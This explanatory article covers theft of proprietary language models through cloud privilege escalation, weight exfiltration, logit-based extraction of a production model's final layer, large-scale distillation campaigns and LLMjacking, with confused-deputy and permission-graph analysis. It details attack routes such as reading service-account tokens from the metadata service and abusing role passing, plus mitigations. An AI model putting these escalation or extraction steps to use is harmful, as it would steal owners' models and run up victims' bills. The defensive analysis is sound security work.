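# Theft of Proprietary Language Models through Cloud Privilege Escalation

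## What a cloud AI platform stores and who can reach it

A language model is stored as a set of files. Many companies keep those files on managed AI platforms, which are cloud services that train, store and serve models on the provider's machines. The best known are Google's Vertex AI, Amazon's SageMaker and Bedrock, and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. In theft through cloud privilege escalation, a person or program with few permissions on such a platform gains more than the owner intended and uses them to copy a model. The thief sends the storage system an ordinary request for a file, under an identity that has permission to read it, and doesn't need to break any encryption or enter a data centre. The damage from an intrusion therefore depends on which files the platform holds and which identities can read them.

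Most of the published research concerns Google's platform, formerly called Vertex AI. Google made it part of a larger product on April 22, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The titles of Google's roles and most of the security literature still use the old name.

### Weights, base models and adapters

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and the matching software can run the model on their own machines, without the owner's usage limits, logs or fees.

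The size of a weight file is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bytes per parameter, usually one or two. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 GB, and one with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes 1 TB, which fits on a single consumer hard drive.

Most companies that want their own large model start from a base model, a large general model that somebody else trained, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own examples, such as insurance claims or support transcripts. Fine-tuning can change every weight, which produces a file as large as the base model. A method that needs less computing power leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves.

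The usual kind of adapter is the low-rank adapter. For an m by n weight matrix W in the base model, full fine-tuning learns a change that is also m by n. A low-rank adapter instead learns two thin matrices, B of size m by r and A of size r by n, where r is a small rank the engineer picks. For an input x, the adapted model computes Wx + BAx. The adapter therefore adds r(m + n) parameters, while full fine-tuning adjusts mn.

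A rank-16 adapter on an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix holds 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters, one 256th of the matrix's 67 million or so. If the engineer adapts four such matrices in each of 80 layers, the 320 adapters together hold about 84 million parameters, or 168 MB at two bytes each. A base model of that width and depth would have around 70 billion parameters, roughly 800 times as many. The full set of adapters can be sent over an ordinary office connection in seconds.

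The adapter is small, but it holds most of what the customer paid for. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, a report from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that a thief with a company's adapters could replicate its tuning and expose sensitive information from the training data. Replication also requires the base model, because an adapter records only the difference from one particular base model, and BAx is of no use without Wx. If the base model is open, meaning that its developer has published the weights, the thief can download them and has the complete product. If the base model is closed, the stolen adapter will not run on the thief's own machines. The exposure is then smaller but still real, since the thief may be able to infer something about the training data from the adapter's numbers.

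### The path of a fine-tuned model

Google divides a managed service between two kinds of project. The customer owns and administers the customer project. Google Cloud defines a tenant project as one that Google owns and uses to host the service's resources for a single customer. This division keeps each customer's resources separate from other customers', and the customer doesn't have to run any servers.

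Unit 42 traced where each stage takes place when a company fine-tunes a language model on, for example, its support transcripts. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), a later report from the same team, describes a matching division in where the work happens for models that customers upload themselves.

1. **Training job.** The transcripts lie in a storage bucket, a named container for files, in the customer project. The training runs elsewhere. Unit 42 found the tuning in a tenant project dedicated to the customer, and the custom jobs that carry it out in a different tenant project. Google's machines thus read the customer's data across a project boundary.
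2. **Model registry.** When training ends, a new entry appears in the registry, a catalogue of models and their versions, in the customer project.
3. **Storage bucket.** A registry entry is a record, and the weights are files somewhere else. When a customer uploads a model, Google's software library first copies the files to a "staging" bucket, normally in the customer project, and the registry entry refers to them there. A tuned language model was different in Unit 42's tests: the entry was visible in the customer project, but Google had disabled the export button, so the customer could not download the model through the console.
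4. **Serving endpoint.** An endpoint is the network address to which applications send their prompts. When the customer deploys a model, a service identity reads the files and loads them into a serving container, an isolated package of software, in yet another tenant project. Unit 42 found copies of all the deployed models in that project's storage buckets, including the adapters that the customer had no way to export.

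One adapter can therefore have an entry in the customer's project and a file in Google's project. Disabling the button removed a convenient way to download the file but did not change which identities had permission to read the bucket. Locking down every bucket in the customer's own project does not protect the serving copy.

On Amazon's SageMaker, customers can see more of this directly. A training job's settings include the name of the bucket in S3, Amazon's storage service, where the platform saves the results, according to *Mapping of training storage paths managed by Amazon SageMaker AI* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

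### Identities, roles and tokens

Every request to read one of these files is made under an identity, which is a person or program that the cloud recognises.

A cloud platform controls access much as an office building might control where an outside cleaner can go. The front desk has the cleaner on file (an identity), and the file is marked "cleaning", which stands for a list of doors (a role). The cleaner carries no permanent keys. A printer just inside the staff entrance issues a pass that works for a few hours (an access token) and opens those doors for whoever holds it. Some passes also carry a limit, such as "floors 1 to 3" (a token scope), and open only the doors on the cleaning list that are on those floors. The printer (the metadata service) has no keypad or camera because the management assumes that anyone standing next to it is staff, so a stranger who slips in behind the cleaner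 can print the same pass.

A service identity is an identity that belongs to a program. Google's general term for this is "service account", and Amazon's counterpart on SageMaker is the "execution role".

Google's basic roles, Owner, Editor and Viewer, apply across a whole project. Its predefined roles bundle the permissions needed for a particular kind of work, and customers can also write custom roles. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* states that predefined roles often contain more permissions than the user needs, and recommends custom ones. Its example is a role with a single permission, to call an endpoint for predictions, which lets a program use the model but not control the endpoint. According to Google Cloud's table, sending a prompt takes one permission, while tuning a model takes permission to create jobs, upload and deploy models, and read and write files in storage.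 A data scientist who tunes models therefore needs access to storage buckets that an employee who only prompts a model does not, which makes the data scientist's account more valuable to steal.

The metadata service is an address inside each cloud machine from which programs running there obtain the access token for the machine's identity. This saves programmers from writing passwords into their code, where they tend to leak. But the service does not distinguish between programs, so any code on the machine can obtain the token and act under the machine's identity unless it is sandboxed (isolated from the service). Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* states that any process able to query the address has access to all the values there, and tells customers to sandbox any process that should not have them.

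On Google's virtual machines, a program can perform an action only if its identity's role and the machine's token scope both allow it. Google Cloud gives the example of an identity with an administrator role for stored files, on a machine with a read-only storage scope. By default, requests from that machine cannot change the files. But a read-only scope does not prevent theft of a model, because copying requires only read access, and new virtual machines have read access to storage among their default scopes.

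In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), researchers at the security company XM Cyber, report that they obtained the token of a Google service identity. The identity's role included permission to issue tokens for other identities, but the token's limited scope blocked them from doing so. The token still let them read and write storage buckets.

Google does not rely much on scopes either. It calls them a legacy method, notes that they have no effect on calls made through gRPC (a common protocol between programs), and advises customers to set the broadest scope and control access with roles. A program can request a token with narrower scopes, but by default the metadata service returns one with every scope set for the machine's identity, as Google Cloud explains. Programmers can use the narrower token to limit the effect of their own mistakes, but an intruder will use the default one.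 The role therefore matters far more than the scope in determining who can read a model's weights.

### Why the platform has an identity of its own

The training job in the example runs in a tenant project and needs transcripts from the customer project. The storage system rejects any request whose identity lacks permission, even if the request comes from a machine Google owns. The job could in principle use the identity of the employee who started it, but it may run long after that employee has logged off, and a deployed model may need to reload its files at any hour. The employee's permissions may also cover much that is unrelated to the job.

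Cloud providers give the AI platform its own service identities. Google calls the ones it creates and manages "service agents". According to Google Cloud's *Workload Manager service agents*, Google's services use them to reach resources in a customer's project on the customer's behalf. Google Cloud's *Service agents* lists nine under the AI platform's main programming interface, and Google automatically grants six of them a role on the customer's project. Customers do not have to create service agents and may not notice them, because the console shows the roles Google has granted only after an administrator ticks a box to include them.

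Google says the roles of its service agents contain the minimum permissions each agent needs to function. The minimum for the whole service is still very broad for any single job, because Google cannot know in advance which bucket a customer's training code will need. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* calls the permission to create custom training jobs "highly privileged", because such a job in effect gives its creator editor-level access to other services in the customer project, including stored files and the datasets in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

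Custom training code runs by default as the Custom Code Service Agent, the subject of the "highly privileged" warning. When a custom-trained model answers prompts, it runs by default under a separate account that Google manages. The only permission Google Cloud documents for that account is to read the model's own files, and customers cannot adjust its permissions. Customers can replace either default with their own service account that reaches only the buckets they choose. Even then, batch inference (running a model over a large stored set of inputs) still uses the service agent to read and write storage.

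An Amazon SageMaker job runs under an execution role, and the policies attached to that role determine what it can reach. According to AWS, Amazon's ready-made full-access policy lets the role perform certain actions on any bucket or file with "sagemaker" in its name and list the contents of every other bucket. Under that policy, the role has more access to a bucket called "sagemaker-models" than to one called "legal-models". AWS also publishes a narrower policy that confines the role to specific buckets.

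### Models that customers can call but not copy

Many of the models on these platforms are closed. In November 2026 Google Cloud was offering its own Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and it had just made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Customers send prompts to an endpoint and receive answers, but the weight files never enter the customer's project. A thief who took over every identity in that project could run up a large bill but could not copy Gemini or Claude from its buckets. The companies that serve these models control the storage that holds the weights, and a thief would need an identity in those companies' systems to steal them.

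A developer that trains its own large model on rented machines is an ordinary customer of the cloud provider. The developer may store the complete weights in a storage bucket that it administers itself.

For most customers, the files at risk are adapters, fine-tuned copies of open models, models they trained elsewhere and uploaded, and the training data often stored nearby. Permissions can limit which identities read these files, but at least one must keep access because the platform has to read a model to serve it.

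## Four ways to take a model: copying files, querying, distillation and hijacked access

Attackers can take a model by copying its files. They can also use the endpoint that answers prompts to calculate some of the model's weights, train a rival model on its answers, or run it at somebody else's expense. People call all four methods "model theft", but they require different permissions and give the attacker different things.

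Weight exfiltration means copying a model's weight files out of their owner's control. The attacker ends up with the model, or with an adapter if that is what the files contain. After breaking in, the attacker only has to transfer the files. Privilege escalation on a cloud platform leads to this kind of theft.

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. The attacker does not need access to the model's files, but the answers must contain enough numerical detail to make recovery possible.

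Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

LLMjacking (from "LLM", large language model, and "hijacking") means using stolen credentials to run a model at the victim's expense, without copying it.

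| Method | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker ends up with | Cost | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight exfiltration | An identity that can read the stored files | The model or adapter itself | The break-in, then a file transfer | Restrict which identities can read the files and where data can go |
| Model extraction | Permission to send queries, usually with numerical scores in the answers | All of a simple model, or one layer of a large language model | Query fees, from cents to thousands of dollars | Return fewer or less precise scores |
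| Distillation | Permission to send queries in large numbers | A different model that imitates some of the original's skills | Query fees, plus the cost of training the new model | Detect coordinated accounts and limit what answers reveal |
| LLMjacking | A stolen credential that can call the model | Use of the model until the owner revokes the credential | Little for the thief, up to $1 million for the victim | Protect credentials, cap spending and set quotas |

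Lawfare, a site on law and national security, uses the terms differently, treating "model extraction" as another name for distillation attacks. Both methods learn from a model's answers, but they usually have different aims. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that seek accuracy, meaning a copy that performs as well on some kind of task, from attacks that seek fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the same answer to every input. Distillers want accuracy, while the extraction research below is about fidelity.

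### Solving for a simple model

Extraction is older than today's language models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied cloud services that returned a confidence value with each prediction.

One target was logistic regression, a simple model that a bank might use to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and turns the total into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). Anyone who sees p can recover the total, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the n weights and β, and n + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for them.

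An attacker can recover a logistic regression model with a single input x from two queries. If the model returns a probability of 0.27 when x = 0 and 0.73 when x = 1, the log-odds are about −1 and 1, so the intercept β is about −1 and the weight w is about 2.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, a smaller prediction service. Copying one logistic regression on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of branching questions, have no such equation to solve. The researchers instead used the confidence values to tell paths through the tree apart. They recovered the larger of two trees on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. BigML's minimum charge was $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription. Copying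 the larger tree would therefore have cost between $0.40 and $20.

Withholding confidence values, the obvious defence, makes extraction harder but does not prevent it. Using only the predicted labels, the researchers still built copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Recovering one layer of a production language model

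A large language model has billions of unknowns, and most of its calculations are not linear, so nobody can solve for the whole model this way. Carlini and colleagues targeted the last step, which is linear.

A language model turns a prompt into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. It then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The product, z = Wh, contains a score for each token, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than d. In Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens and d ranged from 4,096 to 8,192, so each list of 32,000 scores was computed from a hidden vector of only a few thousand numbers.

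Suppose an attacker sends many prompts and makes the score lists the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. W has only d columns, so the rank of Q (the largest number of its columns of which none is a combination of the others) cannot exceed d. With more than d varied prompts, the rank is in practice exactly d, so the attacker can find the model's width, d, by computing the rank of Q.

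Take a model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The attacker sees only the three columns of answers.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| never | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The secret hidden vectors behind the answers are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). In every row, answer 3 equals answer 2 plus twice answer 1. Any further answer would also be a weighted sum of the first two, so the attacker concludes that d = 2.

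The first two answers also reveal most of W. Side by side, they form the matrix WG, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), where G is the 2 by 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker can't work out G from these answers, because WG multiplied by the hidden vector G⁻¹h produces the same scores as W multiplied by h. But WG keeps the linear relations between tokens, so its row for "maybe" is the sum of its rows for "yes" and "no", as in W.

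Real scores contain rounding errors, so no answer is an exact mix of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which breaks Q into independent directions and measures the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after the d-th, and the directions before the drop give W up to the unknown G. For five of the six open models tested, the method's estimate of d was off by at most one. For the sixth, the small version of GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers then found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

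Commercial services did not return complete lists of scores. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising different tokens' scores, the researchers could bring those tokens into the top five and piece together the full list.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. Finding the width of ada (1,024) cost $1, and extracting its whole last layer cost $4. For babbage (2,048), the figures were $2 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the results but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the whole last layers of those two would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it, to keep the weights secure.

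OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggested, among other defenses, forbidding customers from adjusting scores and viewing log-probabilities in the same query, because having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. It also showed that an attacker could recover scores without log-probabilities by making more queries.

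The attack recovers only the model's last layer. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that layer is a 32,000 by 8,192 matrix with about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those are not linear. They also left open whether this kind of extraction threatens developers more than distillation already does.

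Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that in October 2026 the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, from one model to another. These traces are valuable training material, so access to them could make distillation cheaper.

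### The distillation campaigns of 2026

A distiller writes prompts that exercise a skill, collects the original model's answers, and trains their own model to produce similar ones. This takes a great many answers but doesn't require access to the original model's weights.

The most detailed count is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). According to Anthropic, three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of unrelated customers.

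The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would hardly stand out for a busy programmer. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. DeepSeek used some prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others to have it grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use those grades as the reward signal when training a model by trial and error. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

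Other American developers reported campaigns. Google cited one that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

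On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They advised developers to watch for suspicious accounts and prompts, share what they find with cloud platforms and one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could also spoil them for honest customers whom developers suspect by mistake.

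The agencies made errors in their list of models. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and DeepSeek had released R1 at the start of that year. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI itself had published. These mistakes are a reason for caution about the advisory's more detailed claims, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

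China's government rejected the warning the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The agencies had already accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique. They objected to how the firms obtained the answers, which the ministry did not address by calling the technique common.

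In July, a Moonshot employee had answered an earlier accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot drew on Anthropic's Claude Fable model to develop Kimi K3. The employee, Randy Xia, said that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Xia's first date appears to be wrong. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 36 days before K3, according to its announcement "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026). That is still far too short to train a large model from scratch, but a developer can add distilled answers to an existing model in the last stage of training, so the dates don't show whether the accusation is true.

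Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several independent researchers were also sceptical, citing a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

The evidence that large-scale distillation happened is fairly good. Several companies reported it separately, and Anthropic gave counts and described how it traced the accounts. The companies have an interest in the outcome, though, and Anthropic used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The evidence on how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model is much weaker. The agencies called it the "core" of these firms' development, but a count of queries can't establish that. To find out, somebody would have to train the model with and without the distilled answers, or see the developer's training records.

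### Running a model on somebody else's bill

An LLMjacker wants only to use a model. Running one always costs somebody money, as the security company Symantec notes in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). A stolen credential lets the attacker shift that cost to the victim, stay anonymous and avoid being banned for abuse.

In November 2026, Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, described several cases from that year in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access.

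Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in one case attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. In another, a reseller of stolen access ran up almost $1 million in model costs on one victim's account while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill, so such a business makes sense only because someone else pays for the computing.

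Several victims had never switched on the AI services that attackers ran in their accounts, so a company can suffer LLMjacking without having a model of its own. One attacker created and deleted a series of service accounts to avoid controls, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much damage the attack was doing. The researchers recommended spending caps, quotas for each model, keys that work only for particular models, and phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. They also advised treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident.

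An LLMjacking intrusion can begin the same way as a weight theft. Attackers start with a leaked key or stolen session, then gain more permissions and search for other credentials, as Muncaster describes. They can also copy the weights if any identity they reach can read the storage bucket.

Spending caps work well against LLMjacking because half a million calls noticeably raise a company's bill. They do little against weight exfiltration because copying a 168 MB adapter costs almost nothing, so a company that relies on its bill to detect intruders could miss the theft of its models.

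### Cases that test the definitions

If an attacker steals a company's key and uses it to collect answers for training a rival model, the attack is both LLMjacking and distillation, because the first term describes how the attacker got access and the second what the attacker did with the answers. It harms both the company that owns the key, which pays the bill, and the model's developer, which loses some of its lead. Revoking the key stops the charges, but the attacker keeps every answer already collected. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report are not necessarily cases of LLMjacking, because someone can open an account under false pretences without stealing a customer's access.

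An attacker who copies an adapter but not its base model has still committed weight exfiltration, because the adapter's weights have left their owner's control. The loss is smaller if the base model is closed, but the kind of theft is the same. A thief who also has a credential for the company's endpoint can use the tuned model there, which is LLMjacking.

A customer who exports its own model as its contract allows is not committing exfiltration, even though the storage system may receive the same request from the same identity as in a theft. The log of a single download is often not enough to distinguish the two, so an investigator has to know who made the request, whether the owner approved it and where the file went. An employee who uses ordinary read access to take a model to a competitor without the owner's approval commits weight exfiltration, even though no privilege escalation is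 involved.

Tuned models that customers can't download from the platform, like the one in Unit 42's tests, are harder to classify. A customer that got around this restriction and copied an adapter trained on its own data would exceed its permissions, but whether the copying was also theft would depend on who owns the adapter under the contract.

### What a distilled copy lacks

Stealing weights may seem unnecessary if a competitor can get most of what it wants by querying the model. Distillation requires no break-in, and it works on closed models whose files are deep inside the developer's systems. The distiller can also start again when a better model appears, as MiniMax did within a day, whereas a stolen file never improves. In an April 2026 memo, Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according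 to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In the same memo, Kratsios wrote that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A distilled model learns from the answers its developer collected. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and would have taught its model much less about, say, medicine. Someone with the weights has all of the original's capabilities, including those that a distiller's queries would miss.

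The distiller also needs a capable model to train and the computing power to train it. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips. A thief with the weights only has to run the model, so groups that could not build a frontier model could still use a stolen one.

Developers can interfere with distillation while it is happening by closing accounts or altering answers, but they can't do anything to a model file that someone has already copied. Distillation also requires query access, so outsiders can't distil a developer's unreleased models, though someone could still steal the weights.

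Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. That endangers the public but doesn't deter distillers. A thief who has the weights could also remove the safeguards by training the model further.

Distillation is a good substitute for theft if a rival laboratory already trains strong models and wants the popular skills of a public one. It works poorly for an attacker who wants an unreleased model, an exact copy, or a model it could not have trained. It is also of little use against most companies' tuned models, which often answer only the company's own staff and software. An intruder who can read the adapter's file can copy it in seconds and has no reason to send the model a million prompts.

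## Privilege escalation and the confused deputy

In a well-run company, few identities can read its model files. An intruder who gets in under any other identity has to gain that permission before stealing the models. Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those the owner intended an identity to have. MITRE's *CAPEC-233* (2014), an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, similarly defines it as gaining the ability to do something one is "not supposed to be authorized to perform".

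Both definitions depend on what the owner intended. In a typical cloud escalation, the platform correctly checks and approves every request because somebody granted each of the permissions, but the permissions together allow more than anybody intended.

A misconfiguration is a setting that gives more access than it should. For example, AWS warns against letting a user attach any role to a service, because this can lead to unintended escalation. Escalation occurs only when someone uses the excess access. Some misconfigurations make escalation unnecessary. If an administrator makes a model bucket public, anyone can download the files.

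Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1068 Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* describes attackers who exploit flaws in an operating system's code to go from an ordinary account to full control of a machine, which could be a rented cloud machine. The owner can stop this kind of privilege escalation by installing a patch, but no patch exists for a role that grants too many permissions.

Credential theft means taking a password, key or token that belongs to someone else. A contractor for the US cybersecurity agency CISA leaked a code repository containing powerful keys to three of the agency's Amazon cloud accounts, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious AI skills, compromised npm packages, and 100+ intentionally vulnerable AWS environments*. The keys were in a file called "Important AWS Tokens.txt". A thief who found them could have used all the access they gave without first escalating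 privileges.

Lateral movement means moving from one compromised system or identity to another. Google Cloud uses the term for service accounts that can impersonate accounts belonging to a different project. The intruder gains nothing if both accounts can read the same files, but the move is also an escalation if the second account can read files that the owner meant to keep from the first. *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) points out that neither account has to be an administrator's.

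eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* describes an intrusion on Amazon's cloud that combined several of these. The attacker, using a compromised user identity, tried and failed to take on administrator roles. But the identity could change the code of an existing function (a small program that the cloud runs on request), which ran under an overly permissive role. The attacker changed the code and eventually used the function to create new keys for an administrator.

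### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The attacker in that case used a program that had more authority than the attacker did. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, named this kind of problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In it, he tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. A customer could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file in that directory.

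The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer who had learned the file's name told the compiler to write its debugging information there. The customer did not have permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Hardy found it hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. It could not refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to ask for that, or in its own directory, because some users had legitimate access there. A rule against writing to the billing file alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given request.

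Tymshare then added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler uses a separate capability for its statistics. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

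### The cloud version

On a cloud platform, the deputy is often a service that runs customers' work. In an AWS example, Alice has no permission to access stored files. If she can pass a role to a service, and that role allows access to storage, the service can read the files on her behalf. A user who may only submit work therefore gains the permissions of the identity that runs it.

In Hardy's case, Tymshare's customer supplied only a file name, and the compiler ran its own code. A cloud customer often supplies the code as well, and that code can request the service identity's token from the metadata service. The customer can then act directly under that identity instead of misleading the service about each file. Shparaga and Hasson call their Vertex AI findings a confused deputy attack, which seems fair because the authority still comes from the service, but better checks on file names would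 not stop it.

Google Cloud doesn't class this as impersonation, because only the service account authenticates. It says the user can still gain access they would not otherwise have. An administrator who removes every permission to impersonate a service account may therefore leave this route open.

Amazon tries to control who can attach a role to a service by requiring a permission called PassRole. However, Amazon checks this permission only when somebody configures the role, as Grzelak explains in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*. A user who can later change the code that runs under that role gets the role's powers without needing PassRole. Grzelak found this on SageMaker's notebook machines, where permission to change what runs at startup was enough.

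PassRole also produces no log entry of its own, because it is a permission and not a request. AWS tells investigators to look at the entry for the request that created or modified the resource that received the role.

### Effective permissions as a graph

These indirect routes are easier to follow on a graph. Each identity is a node, and an edge from u to v means u can act as v. Google Cloud describes several ways an edge can arise. A user may have permission to authenticate as a service account, or to run code on a machine with the account attached. A user who can edit the account's access policy can grant themselves the missing permission.

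Let R(u) be the set of identities that u can reach by following edges, including u itself. Let P(v) be the permissions of identity v, and S(v) the permissions that its token's scope allows. The effective permissions of u are then

E(u) = ⋃ (P(v) ∩ S(v)), taken over every v in R(u).

The intersection reflects Google Cloud's rule that role and scope must both allow an action. If I(u) is the set of permissions the owner intended for u, an escalation path exists when E(u) contains a permission outside I(u).

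A scope can remove edges as well as permissions. For example, a scope stopped Shparaga and Hasson from issuing tokens for other identities. The graph should omit any edge that a scope blocks. The formula also simplifies by giving each identity a single scope. In practice a scope belongs to a token, so two routes to the same identity can lead to different limits.

Suppose an insurer has five identities and three kinds of file: transcripts of support calls (T), adapters (A) and fully fine-tuned models (F). Every token's scope initially allows everything.

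| Identity | Files it has permission to read | Identities it can act as |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | T | Trainer, by creating a training job |
| Trainer, which runs the jobs | T, A | Publisher, by issuing a token for it |
| Publisher, which releases finished models | A, F | None |
| Server, which answers prompts | A, F | None |
| Administrator | T, A, F | Publisher and Server |

The insurer wants the analyst to start training jobs and read the transcripts, but not to read any models. For files, then, I(Analyst) = {T}. The analyst can reach Trainer directly and Publisher through Trainer, so

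E(Analyst) = {T} ∪ {T, A} ∪ {A, F} = {T, A, F}.

An analyst with no direct permission to read a model can in effect read every model file. The security team could try several changes.

| Change | Identities the analyst can still act as | E(Analyst) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trainer, Publisher | T, A, F | A, F |
| Remove the edge from Trainer to Publisher | Trainer | T, A | A |
| Remove Trainer's permission to read adapters | Trainer, Publisher | T, A, F | A, F |
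| Narrow the scope of Trainer's token to reading storage | Trainer | T, A | A |
| Remove both that edge and that permission | Trainer | T | None |

Removing Trainer's access to the adapters doesn't protect them by itself, because the analyst can still get them through Publisher. Narrowing the scope blocks the request for Publisher's token, which has the same effect as removing the edge. But it can't protect the adapters, because Google's scopes can limit a machine to reading storage but not to particular buckets.

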